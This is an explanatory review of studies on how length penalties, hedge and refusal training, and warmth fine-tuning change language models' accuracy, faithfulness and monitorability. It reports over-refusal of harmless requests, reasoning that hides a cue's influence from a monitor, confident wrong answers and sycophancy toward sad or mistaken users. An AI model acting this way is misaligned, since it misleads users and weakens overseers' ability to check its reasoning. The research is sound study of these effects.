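The hard limit gives the two shorter right answers the same reward, so a model that already stays within the limit gets no extra reward for writing less. The group penalty always gives the shorter one a higher reward. Because it divides by the range of lengths, a gap of 10 tokens between the shortest and longest responses produces the same difference in penalty as a gap of 3,000.

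### What happens to accuracy?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the rules to three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and about 2,200 competition maths problems. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 and on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU test. The token counts cover only the reasoning.

| Training | MATH-500 | Tokens | MMLU-Redux | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
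| None | 89% | 5,497 | 87% | 2,221 |
| Hard limit (4,000) | 93% | 1,061 | 86% | 671 |
| Group penalty | 90% | 893 | 85% | 490 |
| Stated target, 512 | 69% | 436 | 79% | 399 |
| Stated target, 1,000 | 75% | 752 | 81% | 608 |
| Stated target, 3,000 | 87% | 2,474 | 84% | 2,032 |

The hard limit and the group penalty shortened the maths reasoning by more than 80% without lowering maths accuracy. The rule seems to matter as well as the length, because on MMLU-Redux the group penalty led to better answers than the 1,000-token target, with fewer tokens.

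L1 did much better in its original study. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 maths problems, and its accuracy was about 1% below a control model trained without a length target. A version that treated the target as a maximum matched the control. But the control also had to finish within 4,000 tokens during training, so the comparison measures how following a target affects accuracy, rather than the full effect of shortening the reasoning.

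In the newer study, L1 training seems to have partly failed on Olmo3-7B. The model wrote between 1,200 and 1,450 tokens on MATH-500 whether the target was 512 or 3,000, and its accuracy fell from 92% to about 70%. Its other results should therefore be read with caution.

Hou and colleagues lowered their token limit in stages from 4,000 to 2,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then used 65% fewer tokens on four maths tests, and its average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. That model had not had reinforcement learning before, so gains from the training itself may have hidden a loss of accuracy from shorter reasoning. Two models that had already had such training lost 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points of accuracy when their reasoning became 43% and 49% shorter.

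The shorter reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also contained far fewer phrases per 1,000 tokens that signal hesitation or self-correction, slightly fewer that signal checking, and slightly more that signal calculation. Some of the lost text may have been useful. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent while DeepSeek-AI trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, mainly to give correct answers. A length penalty can therefore discourage a habit that reinforcement learning had encouraged.

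*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises reflection as well as length. It reports shorter and slightly more accurate answers on MMLU, although the training used only maths. Stronger length penalties shortened the reasoning further but reduced accuracy more.

### Brevity spreads beyond mathematics

Nearly all of these models were trained only on maths problems, but their reasoning became shorter on other subjects too. Every rule that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested shortened the reasoning on MMLU-Redux. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found the same on science questions, common-sense questions, coding and long documents, with little loss of accuracy. In *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), brevity learned from maths also carried over to open-ended requests.

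L1 controlled length less precisely outside maths. Its average error was about 3% on maths problems, but 20% to 40% on law-school admission questions, graduate-level science questions and MMLU.

This is spread as the first section defined it. Developers who want cheaper reasoning in every subject will welcome it, but it is a problem for those who want short reasoning in one subject and full explanations in another, because a penalty applied only to maths may also shorten the reasoning behind a medical answer.

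### When the thinking section disappeared

A penalty on length can also remove the reasoning section altogether. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, wanted a model to be brief on easy problems while still reasoning at length on hard ones. They gave wrong answers a reward of zero and right answers a reward of

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\text{length}}}$$

With α = 4, shortening a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises the reward from 1.2 to 1.4, while shortening one from 10,000 tokens to 2,500 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.08. The rule therefore gives a stronger incentive to shorten answers that are already short, which tend to be answers to easy problems.

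After training on school maths problems from GSM8K, a model that had always written a separate thinking section wrote one for only 26 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. It still wrote one for 162 of the 500 MATH-500 problems and all 30 AIME problems. The reward had no term for the thinking section, and Ling and colleagues were surprised that the model so often left it out.

The change reduced accuracy only slightly. With α = 4, a 7-billion-parameter model used 87% fewer tokens on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME, it used 29% fewer tokens and did about as well as before. But the thinking section was empty on 98% of the easy problems, so anyone who relied on it to check the model would have had nothing to read. The answers could still contain some working. In one answer, the trained model added two sums of money and subtracted the total from a target.

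A stronger penalty reduced accuracy more. With α = 10, the same model's accuracy fell from 92.4% before training to 78.9% on MATH-500, and from 54.7% to 42.3% on AIME.

Ling and colleagues also tried GRPO but abandoned it because the answers became shorter too quickly. They attribute this to the way GRPO magnifies small differences in length when every sampled answer is right. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes a similar risk, in which the length penalty starts to dominate the reward, accuracy slowly falls and training gradually collapses.

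### Does shorter reasoning still help predict the model's answers?

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The test measures how much the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

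Suppose a model has judged whether a patient has diabetes. Another AI model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the answer, and guesses how the first model will judge a similar patient. It makes one guess without the reasoning and another with it. The faithfulness score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

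For Olmo3-7B before training, the reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. That is 13.7 of a possible 35.8 percentage points, a score of 38%. Mayne and colleagues found scores of 11% to 37% for 18 other models' explanations of their answers. So even before any length penalty, a model's own account only partly helps to predict what it will do.

The table gives the scores on seven sets of questions, which covered medical conditions, income, marketing and moral dilemmas.

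| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Hard limit | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Stated target, 512 | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Stated target, 1,000 | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Stated target, 3,000 | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions, but shorter reasoning did not always reduce it. On Qwen3-8B, the hard limit cut the reasoning by 42% without a significant loss of faithfulness, and the group penalty cut it by 65% while faithfulness rose. Accuracy did not reliably reflect these changes. The group penalty left Qwen3-4B's maths accuracy intact but lowered its faithfulness by almost ten points.

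Most of the loss in faithfulness came from less consistent answers. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 60% of the time and "no" the rest, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time on average, however good the explanation. To estimate this limit, Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and calculated how often a predictor would be right if it always guessed the most common one. By their estimate, a drop in this limit accounted for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 versions that got worse. Across all 15 versions, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

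On the diabetes questions, for example, Olmo3-7B relied mainly on glucose before training. It answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose and "no" for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" for 91% of patients with diabetic glucose, about half of those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed it reliably. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and faithfulness from 76.7% to 11.8%.

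On other questions, training made answers more consistent. Qwen3-8B's consistency in predicting whether breast cancer would return rose from 84% to 90–95%, and its faithfulness rose by 10 to 19 points.

The reasoning became less helpful where a small change in the question changed the model's answer. Even before training, the reasoning lowered predictors' accuracy in these cases by 2 to 3 percentage points. For example, Olmo3-7B answered "no" for one patient and "yes" for another whose only difference was a higher genetic risk of diabetes. Its reasoning about the first patient had dismissed genetic risk, so all three predictors wrongly expected "no" for the second. In 10 of the 15 trained versions, the reasoning lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in such cases, where a reader most needs to know what decided the answer.

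Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with the same models before training. They didn't train a copy on the same problems without a length rule, so some of the lost consistency may come from the maths training itself. Models trained on the same problems under different length rules had different results, which suggests that the way a developer penalises length matters. However, the largest losses were in the L1 versions of Olmo3-7B, which had also become much worse at maths.

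### Can a reader still tell what influenced an answer?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured *monitorability*, which in their tests means whether a monitor, another AI model that reads only the reasoning, can tell that a cue changed the answer. In one test, the cue revealed the user's views, for example through messages that showed their politics. In the other, a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" was added to a medical question to favour a wrong option.

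The score runs from 0 to 1 and allows for cases where the model might have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose the cue raises the share of such answers from 20% to 50%. The cue then accounts for at least 60% of the suggested answers. A monitor that flags 45% of the suggested answers gets 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, for detection. The method multiplies this by a measure of how well the monitor avoids false alarms. If the monitor correctly clears 90% of responses without the cue, and 90% of responses where the cue was present but the model answered differently, the final score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

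Monitorability held up better than faithfulness. When the cue was the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Very short reasoning often still began by summarising the user's profile and linking it to the answer, perhaps because this takes only a sentence.

On the medical questions, most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a 512-token target, which lowered the scores of all three models by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. Olmo3-7B trained with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with a hard limit, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

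Some of the shortened reasoning left the cue out. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. For Qwen3-4B, the reasoning in 37% of such responses mentioned the cue only as support for a conclusion that it attributed to the medical evidence, up from 11%. The scoring rule counts these mentions as failures to reveal the cue's influence, although a careful reader would know that the cue was there.

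Shorter reasoning didn't make the models more inclined to follow the user's views. The effect of those cues barely changed in most cases and fell noticeably in the few others. This is relevant to the previous section's worry that brevity might make models more sycophantic, although the penalty here applied to the reasoning as well as the answer. The medical cues, however, influenced some models more after training. Under the group penalty, a sentence about what doctors most often diagnose raised the share of Olmo3-7B's answers that matched it by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. A monitor can therefore remain good at detecting an influence even as that influence grows stronger.

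Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier studies of monitorability, each of which tested one length penalty. One found no consistent effect, and the other found that monitorability fell on simple artificial tasks. None of this work shows what happens when a model works as an agent on a long task, because the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues had the resources to train were too weak for the available tests.

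### Keeping the reasoning in one language

Developers also train models to make their reasoning easier to read, as DeepSeek-AI did with the language reward described in the first section. If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the language reward is 0.9. Writing the other 100 words in that language would add 0.1 to the total reward, whether or not the answer was correct.

DeepSeek-AI accepted the slightly worse coding that came with its language-consistency reward because people preferred reasoning they could read. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that two later reasoning models, Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, also used such a reward.

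The loss of accuracy may be larger when the target language isn't the model's strongest. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a model trained to respond in the language of the question. A version without the language reward was more accurate but answered every question in English. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, suggest that reinforcement learning may improve accuracy across languages partly because the model is free to reason in a different language from the question. A reward for consistency removes some of that freedom, so DeepSeek-AI's small loss may understate the loss for languages in which a model is weaker.

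## What happens when hedges and refusals are penalised or scripted?

Hedges and refusals matter more than a word like "tapestry" in a story, because users act on them. A user who reads "I'm not sure" may check the answer, and one who reads "I can't help with that" may look for help elsewhere. Training that changes how often a model writes these phrases can therefore change what users believe and which requests the model answers.

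Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how people respond to hedges. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities and the first words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on the system nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. They trusted plain openings such as "The answer is" about as much as those that expressed certainty. So if a penalty removes a hedge, most readers will take the remaining sentence as confident, even though the answer is no more likely to be correct.

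Confident mistakes also had a lasting effect. In a separate game of 50 rounds, new participants saw complete answers and learned after each one whether it was right. Five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded certain for one group, and right but hedged for another. In the last 30 rounds, the wording matched the accuracy perfectly for both groups. In those rounds, the group that had seen needless hedges made the right choice 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the group that had seen confident mistakes. Each group had just 25 people, but the result suggests that users recover more easily from needless hedges than from missing ones.

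### How rewards came to discourage hedges

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from 2023. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening phrase of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. The 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99% that the plain one is preferred.

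The preference data used to train that reward model were far less one-sided, with hedges in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones. The reward model seems to have amplified this small difference into a strong penalty, much as reward models exaggerate a small preference for length. However, replies without an answer are unusual inputs for a reward model, so the scores may overstate how strongly it would penalise a hedge in a complete reply.

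Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards stated confidence. When they added either a high or a low confidence score to the same answer, the reward models favoured the high score whether the answer was good or bad. They also asked models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, before and after RLHF or DPO. The ratings were spread out before this training and clustered near the top afterwards.

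This didn't always make calibration worse. For the Llama model that Leng and colleagues trained themselves, ordinary RLHF reduced calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. A model that always claims to be nearly certain becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

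One of their remedies rewards confidence only when the answer seems good. The reward model first scores the answer without its confidence statement. If q is that score, q̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

$$q + 2\,(q - \bar q)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the average reward-model score is 1 and the model states a confidence of 0.9. An answer that scores 2 earns a reward of 2.8, while one that scores 0 earns −0.8. At a stated confidence of 0.1, the rewards would be 1.2 and 0.8, so the model does better by stating low confidence in the weak answer. When the Llama model answered common-sense questions directly, the method cut calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 without lowering accuracy. But it uses the reward model's score in place of the truth, so it still rewards a confident mistake that the reward model scores highly.

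### Do newer models hedge when they are wrong?

In *Wrong with Confidence* (May 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The hedges that did appear carried some information. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time and an unhedged one 40% of the time.

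Each question also had a version with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. The guesses were wrong 52% of the time, and the models hedged these wrong guesses about as often as they hedged wrong answers to the complete questions.

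These results don't show that training is the cause, because Sadi and colleagues tested finished models without comparing them with versions from before preference training. They make claims only about the models' behaviour. Their prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedges, and they didn't count weaker qualifiers such as "likely" as hedges.

Unhedged answers were right more often, but this doesn't show that penalising hedges would improve accuracy, because the figures compare answers to different questions. The earlier worked example with hedged answers compared different answers to the same question. If a model hedges mainly on hard questions, removing the hedges takes away the reader's warning without making the questions easier.

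### When training adds hedges

Preference training can also increase hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one preference dataset, the answers that AI judges preferred contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the ones they rejected. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

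To check whether wording alone could change a judge's scores, researchers edited the style of 96 answers without changing their claims. "There is" became "there appears to be", and some answers gained an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image". All three judges, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, gave the edited answers slightly higher scores. One judge's average rose from 2.38 to 2.58. The edits combined hedges with other stylistic changes, so this test doesn't show how much of the increase came from the hedges.

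The direction of the side effect therefore depends on who or what supplies the preferences. Extra hedges don't necessarily make a model's answers more honest. If a model hedges its correct descriptions as readily as its mistakes, readers can't use the hedges to decide what to check.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

For hedges to match what a model knows, training has to take account of whether its answers are right. A simple way to do this is to give one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward for answering is

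$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

This is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 10, it should answer only above 91%. With λ = 0, which is the usual setting when training on problems with checkable answers, wrong answers are not penalised, so the model should always answer.

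A style penalty can undo this incentive. If the developer also subtracts μ points for the phrase "I don't know", perhaps because it sounds unhelpful, abstaining scores −μ and the threshold for answering drops to (λ − μ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If μ is at least λ, it should never abstain.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with this reward. One set of experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models abstained on about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned more than a general reluctance to answer.

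They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems. The table gives its results on problems held out from training.

| Penalty λ | Chance of being right needed to answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

The mild penalty nearly halved the number of wrong answers and reduced right answers by only about one per 100 problems. The strong penalty prevented about nine wrong answers per 100 problems but also eliminated 26 right ones. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. Scored that way, the model trained with λ = 0 would get −25 points per 100 problems and the model trained with λ = 10 would get +35.

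In the puzzle experiment, a penalty of λ = 20 was too strong, and the model ended up abstaining on everything. GRPO cannot easily reverse this, because when every sampled response says "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and there is no difference to learn from. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but this fell to 10% by step 300.

Stating the penalty in the prompt worked much less well. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. Training a single model with varying penalties stated in the prompt helped only a little. Its abstention rate on the maths problems varied by 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared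 with 34 for models trained separately at each penalty.

### Caution that depended on an instruction

The training prompts in those experiments stated that the model could abstain, so it is unclear whether it would abstain without being told. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, after training models with a slightly different reward. For short questions, they gave one point for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. By the same reasoning as before, a model should decline only if it has less than a 10% chance of being right.

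Even this small reward came with a large change in the main experiment. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 66% to 29% of questions, and its correct answers rose from 34% to 45%. The model also became more cautious in long answers. On FactScore, a difficult test of long factual answers, it declined about 30% of requests, and its average number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The share of those claims that were correct rose from 29% to 76%.

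Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution that the model learned from short questions and carried over to long ones. But they also trained the model on long answers, with a reward that required every claim to be correct. That reward could have taught the same behaviour directly, since a model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

In a separate test, the caution didn't generalise. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions, where the right response is to decline, fell to zero.

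This is surprising because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. The model may have almost never written "I don't know" unless told to, which would have left training with almost no such responses to reward on those prompts. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they report only one result, with no breakdown by model. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Developers who test a model's caution should also test it without that instruction, since users may reach the model through products that leave it out.

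### What a stock refusal sentence teaches

Many refusals begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" and then give a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested what the stock sentence adds. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the models learned by imitating examples rather than from a penalty.

They started with models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trained them on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful or unsafe ones. Only the responses to the 256 unsafe requests differed between versions of the training data. Some versions placed the stock refusal sentence at the beginning, middle or end of the response, and others kept only that sentence or only the reason for refusing. For example, a full response to a question about microwaving a fork would apologise, decline and then explain that metal can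 cause sparks, while the reason-only version would give just the explanation.

The table shows how often the trained Llama-3.1-8B models complied with each kind of request. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", where "kill" means to stop a program. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests.

| Response to unsafe requests in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
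|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stock sentence in the middle | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Stock sentence at the end | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Stock sentence only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reason only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| First sentence of the reason only | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Removing the stock sentence raised compliance with harmless requests on XSTest from 0.39 to 0.71. Just moving it away from the beginning produced more than half of that gain. Length does not explain the effect, because in the last row a single sentence of the reason averaged 98 characters, close to the stock sentence's 89, but led to far fewer false refusals.

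Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to link words such as "kill" with the first words of a refusal and to attend less to the rest of the request. To test whether the opening had to express a refusal, they put "Thank you for asking!" before each reason instead. XSTest compliance was only 0.44, almost as low as with the stock refusal. Using 15 differently worded refusals raised compliance to 0.55, so some of the harm came from repeating the same words.

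In another test, they added the stock sentence only where the request contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 0.88 to 0.72, but compliance with those requests stayed at 0.88 or higher when the stock sentence accompanied other words. The result for "money" was less clear. Compliance with "money" requests fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the stock sentence accompanied "money", but it also fell to 0.42 when the sentence accompanied any of the other four words. Each figure comes from only 50 requests.

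The way Kim and Kim scored false refusals may exaggerate the benefit. Their AI judge counted a response as a refusal if it contained any refusal or ethical warning, even if it then gave the information. A model trained to write "I'm sorry" could therefore score worse without being less useful. The scoring can't explain the whole difference, since the version with "Thank you for asking!" also scored badly and its training responses contained no stock refusal.

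Removing the stock sentence did little harm to safety. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.02 to 0.06 on MaliciousInstruct and stayed at 0.02 on AdvBench. On four tests that include disguised harmful requests, average compliance was 0.20 without the sentence and 0.21 with it. Larger models showed the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-72B, removing the sentence raised XSTest compliance from 0.42 to 0.79, while compliance on each of the two harmful sets rose by only 0.01.

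More safety data made over-refusal worse when the responses were only stock refusals. As the number of unsafe requests in training grew from 256 to 2,048, the Llama model's XSTest compliance fell from 0.48 to 0.16. When the responses gave only reasons, compliance barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70.

Penalising the stock sentence in reinforcement learning could be much riskier than removing it from training examples. Kim and Kim gave the model another safe response to imitate, but a penalty doesn't specify what should replace the refusal. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with the stock sentence 90% of the time, explains the danger without the stock sentence 6% of the time, and complies 4% of the time. If training found the best policy under a very strong penalty, the stock refusals would disappear and the other two responses would keep their relative odds, so the model would explain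 the danger 60% of the time and comply 40%, unless another reward discouraged compliance.

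## Does training a tone change the accuracy of answers?

Tone runs through a whole response, so training it changes far more of the text than removing a phrase does. Developers who make a model friendlier usually assume that the facts in its answers will stay the same. The warmth study from the first section tested that assumption, using imitation rather than a penalty.

### Rewriting real conversations in a warm tone

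Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They sorted these into six types, including factual questions, coding and refusals, and sampled equally from each to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every response in the voice of the user's closest friend. Its instructions, printed in the study's preprint, were to keep all factual details, add little length, reassure the user and validate the user's feelings. To check the rewrites, the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals.

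The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the warm responses, and tested each after two passes through the data. To measure warmth, they used the small model GPT-2 to calculate how much more likely a text was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

The researchers tested accuracy with four sets of questions. Besides TriviaQA, they used TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that they reworded as questions about a relative. The fourth set came from a test called MASK and had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

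### How much did accuracy fall?

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for model and task. For example, when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small replied that many people believe he did and cited declassified documents.

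The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, as in "I'm feeling down about everything lately." It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

To test sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to each question, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about seven points without the false belief, so only about four points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user. When users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

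These averages hide large differences between models. The table, based on results in the preprint, shows how many percentage points each model's error rate rose after warmth training, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
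| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

When users expressed sadness, the harm to accuracy more than doubled in Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but it shrank in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The rise of 10 to 30 points quoted in the first section is the study's headline figure, and it is closer to the worse cases than to the typical one.

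Warmth training barely changed scores on MMLU and GSM8K, or the share of harmful requests the models refused on AdvBench. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So the training didn't cause a general loss of ability in the other four models, even though they made more mistakes in conversation.

### What the controls rule out

Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Longer responses were more accurate by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the difference in length would explain less than half a point of the rise in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues still found a rise of 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

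A change in refusals could explain a little more. The researchers left refusals out of the error rates, except on disinformation questions, where they counted them as correct. The original Llama-70B declined 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts and the warm version declined 50. Llama-8B showed a similar drop. If the warm Llama models got every extra question they answered wrong, their MedQA error rates would rise by at most about five points. The other three models refused so few MedQA questions that this explanation hardly applies to them.

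The cold control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The final version of the study added GPT-4o to the two models in the preprint, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. A caption in the preprint reversed the signs, so the 13-point rise mentioned in the first section was actually a fall. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

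This result shows that the choice of conversations was not enough on its own to lower accuracy, and that training a new style need not lower it. It also suggests that factual errors introduced by the warm rewriting are an unlikely cause. GPT-4o produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so a fact lost in the first rewriting would usually be missing from both.

The control can't isolate the effect of warmth from the effects of everything that came with it. For example, an original response might say "No, antibiotics don't work on colds", while the warm version says "I completely understand why you'd hope antibiotics would help, but they don't usually work on colds." The facts are almost the same, but the correction is softer. A check of 50 responses could easily miss such a slight shift, and removing the warmth afterwards might make the correction firm again. The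 models may therefore have learned to soften corrections, which the instructions to validate and reassure would encourage.

Finally, the researchers used a prompt to ask three models to be warm, without fine-tuning them. This sometimes reduced accuracy too, so fine-tuning isn't the only cause of the trade-off, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and 9 points on questions that included a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose by 4 points.

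### What happens without any change of tone?

A cold tone may itself improve accuracy, so comparing warm models with cold ones could exaggerate the harm from warmth. A neutral control is a model trained on the same conversations without rewriting them. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, included this control for three models of about 8 billion parameters. They rebuilt the dataset at ten times the size and trained each model on either the original ChatGPT responses or warm versions of them. The table shows the three models' average scores.

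| Test | Before training | Original responses | Warm responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| MASK | 50% | 46% | 55% |

Training on the original responses reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. For these models, someone who compared only the warm version with the untrained one would have wrongly attributed the losses to warmth.

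The result doesn't overturn the earlier study, because the experiments differed in important ways. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the earlier study found the harm in free-text answers and almost none on the multiple-choice MMLU. Shi and colleagues also trained only small models, and on much more data. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, which were larger, showed little or no harm from the same kind of conversations. Imitating the original responses may itself lower accuracy, because they came from versions of ChatGPT available in 2023 or earlier.

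The sycophancy test also could not have detected much of an increase, because the three models already chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 94% to 96% of the time before any training.

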